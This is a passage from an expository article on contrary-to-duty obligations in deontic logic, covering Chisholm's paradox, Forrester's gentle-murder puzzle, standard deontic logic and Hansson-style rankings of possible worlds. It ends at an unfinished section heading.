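# Contrary-to-duty obligations and the logic of conditional obligation

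## Obligations that arise when an obligation is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a conditional obligation whose condition holds only if someone violates another obligation. For example, you have a duty to keep your promise, and a contrary-to-duty obligation to apologise if you break it. The subject belongs to deontic logic, which studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a field of its own in 1951, borrowing heavily from the logic of necessity and possibility. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm used four sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours but does not to show that a sensible set of duties can become contradictory when expressed in such a logic. Logicians have since proposed many ways to fix this problem.

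Contrary-to-duty obligations are common in ordinary life. A borrower ought to return a library book by the due date, and if she does not, she ought to pay a fine. A driver ought not to hit anyone, and if he does, he ought to stop and call an ambulance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* connects these obligations with guilt, confession, compensation, punishment and damage control. It explains that we need them because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do then. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) also consider contrary-to-duty obligations a key problem for systems of autonomous software agents, because such agents can decide to follow a norm or violate it.

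### Primary obligations, violations and reparation

A primary obligation is one that holds before anything has gone wrong. A violation occurs when something is obligatory but does not happen. In symbols, Oφ and not-φ are both true, where O means "it is obligatory that" and φ is any statement.

An obligation can hold even when it is not fulfilled, and this separates obligation from necessity. Whatever is necessary is also true, but people fail to do obligatory things every day. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, describes a system that missed this difference. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926 in which "A ought to be the case" turned out to be provably equivalent to "A is the case", so no duty in his logic could ever be violated.

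A conditional obligation is contrary-to-duty if its condition can be met only by violating a primary obligation. "If you go to help your neighbours, tell them you are coming" is not contrary-to-duty, because you meet its condition by doing your duty to help them. The classification therefore depends on what the primary obligation is. Suppose a driver's primary obligation is not to hit anyone. Then "if you have hit someone, stop" is contrary-to-duty, since only a driver who has violated the primary obligation can meet the condition. If his obligation is only to drive with care, he can fulfil it and still hit a pedestrian who runs into the road. He must still stop, but the duty to stop is then an ordinary conditional obligation.

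A duty that depends on a breach can come after the breach, as an apology does, but it can also come before it or at the same time. Under the instruction "if you will not keep your promise to meet him, call him", the call is due beforehand, while the promise is still unbroken and perhaps can still be kept. In the best-known awkward case, which the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984, the breach and the duty coincide: you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently.

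A contrary-to-duty obligation is reparational when fulfilling it counts as making up for the violation. The obligation to kill gently if one kills is not reparational, because killing gently does nothing to make up for killing. A driver who has hit someone may have a duty to call an ambulance, which limits the harm, and a reparational duty to pay compensation, which is meant to repair it. A further question, important for contracts, is whether a payment repairs a breach or is simply the price of doing the forbidden thing.

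### Exceptions, overrides, dilemmas and penalties

Several other situations look like a duty followed by a second duty for those who break the first. The easiest to mistake for it is the exception. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, set the two side by side in an imaginary set of regulations for holiday cottages:

1. Cottages are to have no fence.
2. Where a cottage has a fence all the same, the fence is to be white.
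3. A seaside cottage is allowed a fence.

They intend rule 2 as a contrary-to-duty obligation and rule 3 as an exception to rule 1. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence does not violate rule 1, because rule 1 does not apply to her cottage. An inland owner with a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1, so he has to pay any fine for having a fence. An inland owner with a red fence violates both. An inspector who sees a white fence has to know where the cottage is to tell whether the owner is in breach.

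An exception to a rule can be an obligation as well as a permission. According to *Deontic Logics of Defeasibility*, a rule that one ought to do A given B is defeasible (open to defeat) in a body of norms if that body also contains a rule for some narrower case, B together with C, under which one may or ought to refrain from A. The chapter's example is the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, which bans using force against other people but allows it in particular circumstances. The ban does not cover force used in those circumstances, so someone who uses it has not violated the ban and then made up for the violation.

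An override involves two obligations that apply to the same situation, one weightier than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a parent who has agreed to meet a friend for a light lunch when their child starts to choke. The parent cannot both keep the appointment and rush the child to hospital, and the child clearly comes first. Missing lunch does not violate the obligation to be there, because the stronger obligation overrides it. It may well be decent to call the friend afterwards and explain, which is probably why people sometimes describe the case as a justified breach. In everyday speech, one could equally call it an exception to the rule about keeping appointments, and the line between exceptions and overrides is not sharp. The useful difference is that an exception limits when a rule applies, often in advance, while an override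 resolves a conflict between two obligations on a particular occasion.

The most important distinction here is between violating an obligation and cancelling it, as exceptions and overrides both do. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) argue that an adequate logic has to separate the cancelling of an obligation by other conditional obligations from the overshadowing of an obligation by its own violation. A cancelled obligation is no longer in force, but an overshadowed one still is. As van der Torre (1997) puts it in *Reasoning about Obligations*, a violated obligation "is only no longer a cue for action". There is no point in telling someone on Saturday to keep a promise that was due on Friday, but it is still true that she broke it, and the apology she owes makes sense only because she did.

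Some researchers borrowed techniques from non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can lead us to withdraw an earlier conclusion, and let the contrary-to-duty obligation block the primary one whenever the two seemed to clash. This restores consistency, but Prakken and Sergot object that the logic no longer represents the violation. If rule 2 defeats rule 1, the logic cannot describe an inland owner who complies with rule 2 and breaks rule 1, so it cannot explain the fine. Van der Torre makes the related objection that the sentences never conflicted, so a method for resolving conflicts does not address the underlying problem.

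A dilemma is a conflict between obligations in which neither overrides the other. If you promise Jones that you will meet him this afternoon and promise Smith, with equal seriousness, that you will not, you will break a promise whatever you do. The obligations "keep your promise" and "if you break it, apologise" do not conflict in this way, because you can satisfy both by keeping the promise. If you break it, you can no longer meet the primary obligation, but you can still meet the contrary-to-duty one by apologising.

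A penalty differs from a contrary-to-duty obligation in that it need not require anything of the offender. A library may, for instance, suspend the card of a borrower whose book is overdue. "If the book is late, you must pay a fine" does require something of the borrower, and failing to pay would be a second violation. A fine can thus be the content of a contrary-to-duty obligation. Conversely, a contrary-to-duty obligation need not impose a penalty. In Van der Torre's example, nobody should deal in drugs, and anyone who does should pay tax on the trade. The tax is due because there has been trade, and paying it neither punishes nor excuses the dealing.

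One tradition defines obligation in terms of sanctions. In the 1950s the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if p does not happen, then s", where s originally stood for something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". Under this definition every violation leads to the same s, which by itself indicates that something has gone wrong but not what the violator ought to do next.

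### Standard deontic logic in brief

In most of the debate, the point of comparison is still a formal system called standard deontic logic, or SDL. Broersen and colleagues point out that the name is now a misnomer, since few specialists still treat the system as a standard.

SDL begins with ordinary propositional logic. Small letters stand for statements, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow → stands for the material conditional, the simplest formal version of "if … then". The formula A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If you do not break your promise, the material conditional "you break your promise → the moon is made of cheese" is true. This is harmless in mathematics but very awkward for duties that apply only under a condition that ought never to hold.

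SDL adds the operator O to this language, and logicians interpret it using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every statement is either true or false. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, those in which everything obligatory at that world happens. Oφ is true at a world if φ is true in all of its ideal worlds, and φ is permissible there if it is true in at least one of them. The actual world need not be among its own ideal worlds, so SDL can easily represent a violation. If you ought to keep your promise and do not, then k ("you keep your promise") is true in every ideal world and false in the actual one.

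Two principles of SDL do most of the work in later arguments.

According to the principle of closure under logical consequence, whatever follows logically from what is obligatory is also obligatory. This holds in the possible-worlds picture because if φ is true in every ideal world and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true in every ideal world. The same goes for whatever follows from several obligations taken together. The principle has odd results. The oldest is that an obligation to post a letter yields an obligation to post it or burn it. Prakken and Sergot still think that some form of the principle has to stay, because someone told not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling.

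Axiom D, ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ), rules out a proposition and its negation both being obligatory. It holds because SDL requires every world to have at least one ideal world. If Oφ and O¬φ were both true, φ and ¬φ would both be true at that ideal world, which is impossible.

Dropping axiom D from a system like SDL makes room for dilemmas, but a single conflict then makes everything obligatory, a result known as deontic explosion. Suppose Oφ and O¬φ are both true. By propositional logic, φ and ¬φ together entail every statement r, so closure gives Or for any r. The same result follows in terms of worlds, since φ and ¬φ can both hold in all the ideal worlds only if there are no ideal worlds, and then every statement trivially holds in all of them.

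### Why the ideal is no guide after a breach

SDL defines what ought to be done as what happens in the ideal worlds. This works reasonably well for primary obligations but fails after a breach, for a reason unrelated to the details of the axioms.

In the promise example, Ok is true, so you keep the promise in every ideal world. Let a be "you apologise for breaking it", and suppose that nobody can apologise for breaking a promise that they kept. Then you don't apologise in any ideal world, and by the definition of O you ought not to apologise. This still follows on Saturday, after you have failed to turn up, because the ideal worlds are the same as they were on Monday, when you made the promise. Nobody in them has broken a promise, so we cannot use them to work out what someone who has broken one ought to do.

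Formalising the instruction as O(¬k → a), "it ought to be that if you do not keep your promise, you apologise", does not help. This formula is true because ¬k is false in every ideal world, which makes the material conditional true in all of them. But O(¬k → ¬a) is true for the same reason. In fact, O(¬k → b) is true for any b, including "you burn down your friend's house", so formulas of this kind cannot distinguish good instructions for a breach from bad ones.

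The difficulty extends to duties that few people would think of as remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who ought to lock the front door at night. This norm would not exist if nobody had ever stolen or killed. If the ideal worlds are those in which no one has ever violated any obligation, they contain no burglars, and the duty to lock the door cannot be derived from them. The parent may be blameless, since the violations are other people's. Those worlds would also lack many ordinary precautions and most of criminal procedure.

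Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to SDL's division of worlds into only two classes, ideal and non-ideal. Under the rule against fences, the world with a white fence and the world with a red one are both non-ideal, so SDL cannot prefer either. Yet rule 2 does rank them. It presupposes a fence and picks out, among the worlds that have one, those closest to the ideal set by the regulations. Van der Torre describes the agent's position in the same terms. Once she can no longer achieve the ideal, she should consider the best state still possible given the violation. To express this, a logic needs degrees of goodness among non-ideal worlds and a way to make an obligation relative to a circumstance. The usual notation for such an obligation is a two-place operator, O(B/A), which means that B is obligatory given A.

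## Chisholm's paradox and its variants

Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in *Contrary-to-duty imperatives and deontic logic* (1963), a four-page paper in the journal *Analysis*. In his story Jones has neighbours who need help, and the following four sentences are true:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that he tells them he is coming if he goes.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
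4. He does not go.

These duties are sensible because neighbours who know help is coming can plan for it, and neighbours who wait for someone who never arrives may be worse off than if he had kept quiet. The four sentences also seem consistent and logically independent, meaning that all of them can be true together and none follows from the others. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in a historical survey of deontic logic, treat consistency and independence as the two main requirements for any formal version of the story. They call it perhaps the most important puzzle in twentieth-century deontic logic because it is surprisingly hard to meet both requirements at once.

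### Deriving the contradiction

Let g stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". The translation closest to Chisholm's wording puts O in front of the whole conditional in sentence 2, but only in front of "he does not tell them" in sentence 3. Standard deontic logic (SDL) then yields a contradiction in a few steps:

1. Og (premise: he ought to go)
2. O(g → t) (premise: it ought to be that if he goes, he tells)
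3. ¬g → O¬t (premise: if he does not go, he ought not to tell)
4. ¬g (premise: he does not go)
5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) (an instance of closure under logical consequence)
6. Og → Ot (from 2 and 5)
7. Ot (from 1 and 6)
8. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
9. Ot ∧ O¬t (from 7 and 8)
10. ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) (axiom D)

Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other. In terms of possible worlds, Jones goes in every ideal world, and he tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes, so t is true in every ideal world. But he does not in fact go, so lines 3 and 4 make t false in every ideal world. SDL guarantees at least one ideal world, and t cannot be both true and false there.

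The problem arises even without assuming that Jones does anything wrong. Lines 1 and 2 give Ot, and axiom D then makes O¬t false, so line 3 can be true only if ¬g is false as well. The three duties therefore entail that Jones goes to help (g). This resembles the defect in Ernst Mally's 1926 logic, in which nobody could ever violate a duty.

Computer checks are consistent with this. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes a course in which students test formalisations with software that searches for proofs and counterexamples. The software found a model in which all three of Jones's duties hold and he goes and tells his neighbours. There is no model in which the same duties hold and he stays at home.

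### Four translations, all of them faulty

Chisholm phrased the two conditional duties differently, but Hilpinen and McNamara report that most logicians regard the difference as a distraction. An obvious response is to give both duties the same form, with O either outside both conditionals or inside both. Adding the two mixed forms gives four possible translations. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) went through all four for their own story, in which Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and found none adequate. Benzmüller and colleagues found the same faults using software. In every row of the table, Og stands for the duty to help and ¬g for the fact that Jones does not go.

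| Duty if he goes | Duty if he does not go | What is wrong | What follows about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four formulas contradict each other | Both Ot and O¬t |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The duty if he does not go follows from Og | Ot |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | The duty if he goes follows from ¬g | O¬t |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | One duty follows from ¬g and the other from Og | Neither |

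Because Jones does not go, g → Ot is true as a material conditional, and so is g → Op for any p. The formula therefore does not express a rule about how to visit one's neighbours.

The formula O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og by closure, because g entails ¬g → ¬t. The opposite instruction, O(¬g → t), follows in the same way, as it did with the promise and the apology.

A formalization of Chisholm's sentences should not make the duty not to raise false hopes follow from the duty to help. If it did follow, a legislature that had already passed the duty to help would add nothing to the law by passing the other, and would change nothing by repealing it. But Chisholm's sentence 3 does add something, since one could accept that Jones ought to help and still think that, if he stays at home, he ought to phone and say something encouraging.

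The last column of the table shows a further loss. When O is outside both conditionals, we can derive that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, but we get no guidance on what he ought to do if he stays at home. When O is inside both, we can derive that he ought not to tell them. But Og is still true, and in SDL two obligations combine into one, so it follows that Jones ought to go without telling them, which sentence 2 was supposed to rule out.

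The material conditional also has a fault unrelated to breaches of duty. If p → q is true, then so is (p ∧ r) → q for any added condition r. Hilpinen and McNamara point out that conditional duties do not work like this. Jones ought to tell his neighbours if he is going to help, but it does not follow that he ought to tell them if he is going to help and telling them will cause a disaster. Almost all deontic logicians reject this inference, but both g → Ot and O(g → t) allow it.

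According to Hilpinen and McNamara, deontic logicians now agree almost universally that no combination of a one-place O and a material conditional can express a duty like the one in sentence 3. Some want a new two-place operator for conditional obligation, while others want to keep the one-place O and combine it with a better conditional.

### Why giving up axiom D does not help

The contradiction depends on axiom D, so dropping the axiom makes the four formulas in the first row of the table formally consistent, but it solves none of the other problems. Some philosophers want to drop the axiom independently of the paradox, because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas.

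The derivation does not use axiom D until line 10, so we can still derive line 9 without it, which means that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them. Closure still holds, so this conflict leads to deontic explosion, and Jones ought to go, ought not to go and ought to steal his neighbours' car.

Weakening closure as well would stop conflicts from spreading in this way, but it would still leave a conflict that is not in the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection about its own example, a broken promise, and it applies equally to Jones. Unlike someone who has made two incompatible promises, he could have met all his obligations, by going and telling his neighbours, so believing in moral dilemmas gives us no extra reason to find one here. Prakken and Sergot also prefer to keep axiom D, as a requirement of rationality on systems of norms. They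 would handle real dilemmas by embedding the logic in a non-monotonic one, where a contradiction need not imply everything.

Another quick reply is that the four English sentences really are inconsistent, so a logic that derives a contradiction from them is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we have no independent reason to think they are inconsistent. People may sometimes contradict themselves when they talk about what to do after a breach, but that would not show that they always do.

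### Gentle murder

James Forrester's puzzle of 1984 needs only one conditional duty:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.

Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and n for "Smith murders Jones gently". The derivation depends on the fact that nobody can murder a person gently without murdering them:

1. O¬m (premise)
2. m → On (premise)
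3. m (premise)
4. On (from 2 and 3)
5. n → m (true by the meaning of the words)
6. On → Om (from 5, by closure)
7. Om (from 4 and 6)
8. Om ∧ O¬m (from 1 and 7, contradicting axiom D)

Line 7 is arguably worse than the contradiction, because it means that Smith ought to murder Jones, and the argument for it starts from the fact that he murders him.

Forrester presented the case as the most powerful version of an older objection to closure, the Good Samaritan paradox. If the Samaritan ought to help a man who has been robbed, and helping a robbed man entails that someone robbed him, then by closure someone ought to have robbed him. Hilpinen and McNamara cite a medieval precedent from the theologian Stephen Langton (1150–1228), who observed that a man who wants to visit his sick father does not thereby want his father to be sick. Replacing wanting with obligation turns this into a counterexample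 to closure.

Forrester himself gave up closure, but Prakken and Sergot's point about killing by strangling counts against this. Others looked for the fault in the scope of "ought", reading it so that only the gentleness is obligatory and not the murder. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a solution of this type in 1985. Lou Goble criticised the approach in 1991 and argued for rejecting closure instead.

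Giving up closure would stop the argument at line 6 but leave line 4, which is already hard to accept. Smith may have no justification for harming Jones, so it is odd to conclude that he has an unconditional obligation to murder him gently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* argues that if Smith is going to murder Jones tomorrow but can still easily refrain, it would be strange if the mere fact that he will do something terrible made a slightly less terrible act obligatory today.

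Prakken and Sergot explain why this case is harder than many others. Some solutions to Chisholm's puzzle separate the time of the violation from the time of the duty it triggers, but Smith violates his obligation and murders gently at the same moment. Other solutions treat the condition of a duty as a state of affairs and its content as an act, but here both are acts. A solution that works only for acts doesn't help either, because the rules about cottage fences have the same structure. A white fence is a fence, so if an inland owner has a fence and it ought to be white, closure yields that there ought to be a fence.

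### When the second duty falls due

Chisholm's puzzle has versions in which the contrary-to-duty obligation falls due after the primary one, at the same time, or before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these forward, parallel and backward versions.

The promise and the apology make a forward version. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's telling, which adapts an example from Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, you promise a friend on Monday that you will help her with a task on Friday. You also see her every Saturday. On Monday the following are all true:

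1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise on Saturday.
3. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
4. You do not keep it.

With k for keeping the promise and a for apologising, Ok and O(k → ¬a) yield O¬a, while ¬k → Oa and ¬k yield Oa. The structure is the same as in Chisholm's story, except that time passes between the two duties. By Saturday you can no longer keep the promise. One might say that you ought not to apologise on Monday but ought to on Saturday, and that these obligations don't contradict each other because they hold at different times.

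Prakken and Sergot's original version, as Repplinger presents it in *Contrary-to-duty Obligations*, leaves out the sentence about what to do if you keep the promise. Without that sentence, SDL yields no contradiction, but it still yields the peculiar result that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it. Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity.

Chisholm's own story runs in the opposite direction. Jones might tell his neighbours he is coming as he arrives, but he would more plausibly phone them before he sets out, especially in 1963, before mobile phones. On this reading, the duty about telling falls due before the duty to help. When Jones has to decide whether to phone, he can still go, so we cannot say that he has already breached his duty to help and that his obligations have changed as a result.

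Small changes to the example can hide this difficulty. Arabella has to buy a ticket, whereas Jones has to go and help, and she may well decide whether to buy it before she would call her grandmother. If she decides against it, she has already breached her obligation when she considers calling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shift towards forward examples like this one helped make careful tracking of times look like a promising solution to the puzzle.

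Prakken and Sergot's example of the dog and the warning sign removes time altogether. It consists of possible rules for a residential neighbourhood, here with the addition of a rule for houses that have no dog:

1. There ought to be no dog.
2. It ought to be that if there is no dog, there is no warning sign.
3. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign.
4. There is a dog.

If d stands for "there is a dog" and s for "there is a warning sign", O¬d and O(¬d → ¬s) yield O¬s, while d → Os and d yield Os. The dog and the sign are there at the same time, so the duties cannot be assigned to different times. The rules concern only how things ought to be at the house, not what anyone ought to do, so it might make no difference whether the owner bought the dog or it wandered in. A solution that depends on the difference between acts and circumstances therefore does not apply. Unlike murdering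 gently, which entails murdering, having a sign does not entail having a dog, yet the contradiction still arises.

### The tests for a solution

Some poor solutions would pass if consistency and independence were the only tests. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a longer list in *Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duties* (2002), a handbook chapter that also presents their own logic. Hilpinen and McNamara count seven tests, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine. According to the encyclopedia, Carmo and Jones's logic passes all nine. Because Carmo and Jones wrote both the tests and the logic, it is worth asking why a solution should have to pass each test.

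1. The formulas must be consistent. The closest translation of Chisholm's sentences fails this test in SDL, and so does the translation of Forrester's.

2. The formulas must be logically independent. If one of them follows from the others, the logic has turned a rule that someone might dispute into a triviality.

3. The solution must also work for examples without times or actions, such as the dog and the sign. This test assumes that one solution ought to cover every version of the puzzle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open that different versions need different solutions, but it counts it strongly in favour of a proposal if it handles them all.

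4. The two conditional duties must have the same logical form. "If he goes, he ought to tell them" and "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" differ in their conditions and in what they require, but both are conditional duties. Only the duty to help makes one of them contrary-to-duty. If the neighbours had an infectious disease and Jones ought to stay away, the duty to tell them if he goes would be the contrary-to-duty one, although its wording would be unchanged.

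5. It must be possible to derive actual obligations, meaning what someone ought to do given what is now fixed. Once it is fixed that Jones will not go, we should be able to conclude that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. A logic that gives only conditional duties and never lets us draw this conclusion would be of little use to him.

6. It must also be possible to derive ideal obligations, meaning what someone ought to do if every open option still counted. For Jones, this is to go and to tell his neighbours. This test is difficult to combine with the one about actual obligations. Loewer and Belzer point out that no consistent extension of SDL can contain both deontic detachment, which leads from Og and the duty to tell if he goes to Ot, and factual detachment, which leads from ¬g and the duty not to tell if he does not go to O¬t. A logic that passes both tests has to restrict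 at least one of these inferences or distinguish between kinds of obligation.

7. The logic must be able to represent that a violation has occurred. For Jones, this means that Og and ¬g are both true. SDL passes this test easily, since all four translations contain both formulas. The proposals that fail it are those in which the duty not to tell defeats the duty to help, because Jones would then have done nothing wrong by staying at home.

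8. The solution must avoid the pragmatic oddity. It should not follow that you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it. Unlike a contradiction, this conclusion could in principle be true, but it does not seem to follow from what we were told about the promise.

9. The logical form of each sentence must not depend on the other sentences in the set. Someone who translates a statute into logic should be able to translate a clause about warning signs without first checking whether another clause prohibits dogs. Otherwise, if the legislature later added such a prohibition, the translator would have to go back and rewrite the clause about signs, even though its wording had not changed.

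## Conditional obligation as a ranking of possible worlds

In SDL a world is either ideal or not. Between 1968 and 1974 Sven Danielsson, Bengt Hansson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis replaced this division with a ranking of worlds from better to worse. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, names all four as pioneers of the approach but notes that Hansson's version differed somewhat from the others.

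Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, had already sorted the existing systems into monadic ones, with a one-place O, and dyadic ones, with a two-place O. But some of the dyadic systems consisted only of axioms, with no account of what makes a conditional obligation true. Spohn (1975) reports in *An analysis of Hansson's dyadic deontic logic* that Hansson criticised such systems and proposed three that he defined entirely by their semantics. Spohn considered the third, which uses a ranking, by far the most interesting.

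### Hansson's truth condition

The ranking is a relation between worlds, "at least as good as". Two worlds are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. One world is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. It is simplest to assume that any two worlds are comparable and that there is always a best world among those in which a given possible condition holds, although Lewis rejected the second assumption. Hansson's condition is then:

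O(B/A) is true if B is true in all the best worlds in which A is true.

O(B/A) is true if and only if B is true in every world that ranks best among those where A is true. An unconditional obligation Oφ is O(φ/⊤), where ⊤ is true in every world, so φ has to be true in all the best worlds overall, as in SDL.

In the best worlds of the promise example, you keep your promise and have nothing to apologise for. Given that you break it, we set those worlds aside and look at the best of the remaining worlds, where you apologise. The best worlds overall are the same on Saturday as on Monday, but they no longer determine every obligation.

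A ranking adds little if the language has only a one-place O, because the truth of Oφ depends only on the worlds at the top. Goble proves that SDL has the same theorems whether we allow rankings with any number of levels or only rankings with two. The lower levels make a difference only if the operator has a second place, for a condition that can exclude the top level.

Writing conditional obligations as O(B/A) does not by itself avoid Chisholm's contradiction. If O(B/A) meant "necessarily, if A is true, then OB is true", then "given that Jones does not go, he ought not to tell his neighbours" and the fact that he does not go would together yield O¬t. His other two duties yield Ot, so the contradiction would return. Hansson treats his operator as primitive, which means that he does not define it using the one-place O and some kind of "if".

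Hansson read the condition as describing circumstances, often sad ones, that we take as given and that the agent ought to make the best of. Prakken and Sergot quote his description of dyadic obligations as "secondary, reparational obligations, telling someone what he should do if he has violated" a primary one. He uses "reparational" more broadly than usual, since it would cover a murderer's obligation to murder gently.

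Prakken and Sergot call the condition a context, meaning whatever an agent takes for granted in deciding what to do. When Smith deliberates about how to murder Jones, he takes it for granted that he will murder him. Nobody else has to accept this, and the law can still forbid the murder. On this reading, O(n/m) is advice only for someone who has already set aside the question of whether to murder. This is also why we cannot simply infer from O(B/A) and A that B is unconditionally obligatory. A separate literature discusses this inference.

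### Jones in four worlds

Two facts matter in Chisholm's story, whether Jones goes (g) and whether he tells his neighbours that he is coming (t), so four worlds are enough. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, a survey of these logics, ranks them as follows:

| World | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | Yes | Best |
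| w2 | Yes | No | In between |
| w3 | No | No | In between |
| w4 | No | Yes | Worst |

We can treat w2 and w3 as equally good for now. All three of Jones's duties are true in this model:

1. O(g/⊤): he ought to go. The best world of all is w1, and he goes there.
2. O(t/g): given that he goes, he ought to tell them. He goes in w1 and w2. The better of these is w1, where he tells them.
3. O(¬t/¬g): given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He stays at home in w3 and w4. The better of these is w3, where he does not tell them.

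In Chisholm's story Jones does not go, so the actual world is w3 or w4. Og and ¬g are true in both, so the model represents the violation. It also distinguishes w3, where Jones breaks his duty to help but meets the contrary-to-duty obligation, from w4, where he breaks both.

No contradiction follows. Ot is true because Jones tells his neighbours in the best world. O(¬t/¬g) is also true because he does not tell them in the best world where he stays at home. A contradiction would require O¬t or O(t/¬g), and both are false in the model.

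The four sentences are also independent of each other, which was the other main requirement. Swapping w3 and w4 in the ranking makes only the third duty false, swapping w1 and w2 makes only the second false, and moving w3 to the top makes only the first false. The three duties do not entail that Jones stays at home, since all three are true in w1, where he goes. The duty not to raise false hopes therefore does not follow from the duty to help, whereas O(¬g → ¬t) does in SDL. The two conditional duties also have the same logical form.

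The three duties require w1 to be better than w2 and w3, and w3 to be better than w4, but they do not determine how w2, where Jones turns up unannounced, compares with w3 or w4. This matters if Jones has failed to phone and wonders whether he should still go. If w2 and w3 are equally good, then O(g/¬t) and O(¬g/¬t) are both false, and he may do either. Most people would probably say that he ought to go anyway, which requires w2 to be better than w3.

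### Deriving the ranking from an ordered list of properties

It is implausible that a legislature, or Jones, starts with a complete ranking of possible worlds. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, derive the ranking from a short list of properties in order of importance. Each property must be weaker than the one before it, so that every world with the earlier property also has the later one, but some worlds have only the later one. One world is at least as good as another if it has every listed property that the other has.

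For gentle murder the list has two properties:

1. Smith does not murder Jones.
2. Smith does not murder Jones, or he murders him gently.

Worlds with no murder have both properties, worlds with a gentle murder have only the second, and worlds with a violent murder have neither. This gives a ranking with three levels.

To find what is obligatory under a condition, we go down the list to the first property compatible with that condition. Whatever follows from the property and the condition together is obligatory given the condition. With no special condition, the first property is possible, so Smith ought not to murder Jones. Given that he murders Jones, the first property is impossible, but the second is still possible. Together with the murder, it entails that he murders gently, so O(n/m) is true. Given that he murders Jones violently, neither property is possible and all the remaining worlds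 are equally bad, so nothing further is obligatory. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives the same answers as Hansson's truth condition applied to the derived ranking.

The ranking also changes the most disturbing step in Forrester's argument, where closure led from the obligation to murder gently to an obligation to murder. Closure still applies to obligations that hold under the same condition, so from O(n/m) we can infer O(m/m), "given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him". This means only that Smith murders Jones in the best worlds in which he murders Jones. O(A/A) is true for every possible A, however good or bad. O(m/m) is therefore true in the same model as O¬m, and it does not recommend murder. The English sentence still sounds odd, which is a reason to follow Prakken and Sergot in reading the condition as a context and not as an ordinary "if".

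Chisholm's story shows how much depends on what comes second. The following lists all begin with the property that Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and all of them make his three duties true:

| List of properties, most important first | Ranking | If he has not told them |
|---|---|---|
| He goes and tells; he goes or does not tell | w1, then w2 and w3, then w4 | He may go or stay at home |
| He goes and tells; he goes if and only if he tells | w1, then w3, then w2 and w4 | He ought to stay at home |
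| He goes and tells; he goes; he goes or does not tell | w1, then w2, then w3, then w4 | He ought to go |

The first list produces the ranking in which w2 and w3 are equally good. The first two lists have only two properties each, but they lead to different advice if Jones has not phoned. In the second list, if Jones does not both go and tell, the next best thing is for his actions to match what his neighbours expect. This could make sense if an unexpected visitor would be a nuisance, but not if their roof has fallen in. The third list needs an extra property to express that help matters more than notice. Chisholm's sentences are compatible with each of these views, so advice for every breach requires information that the sentences do not contain.

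A list is also easy to amend. Suppose the law at first only forbids murder, which gives two levels, and the legislature then adds that anyone who murders must do so gently. We can represent the change by adding "if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently" to the end of the list, which amounts to the second property above. We can also change the ranking directly, by moving every world that satisfies the new clause above every world that does not and keeping all other comparisons the same. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that both methods give the same result for clauses of this form. In the example, the lower level splits into gentle and violent murders, and murder is still prohibited.

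The requirement that each property be weaker than the one before is restrictive, because many bodies of rules contain unrelated duties that nobody has ranked. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) instead treats a state where people respect a larger set of prescriptions as preferable to one where they violate some of them. It represents these preferences with conditional preference networks, a compact formalism from computer science. For gentle murder, comparing sets of respected prescriptions gives the same three levels as the list, but in general it leaves some worlds incomparable. Suppose a driver's only violation is illegal parking in one world and driving without insurance in another. Neither world is better without a further judgement about which rule matters more.

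### When a condition becomes more specific

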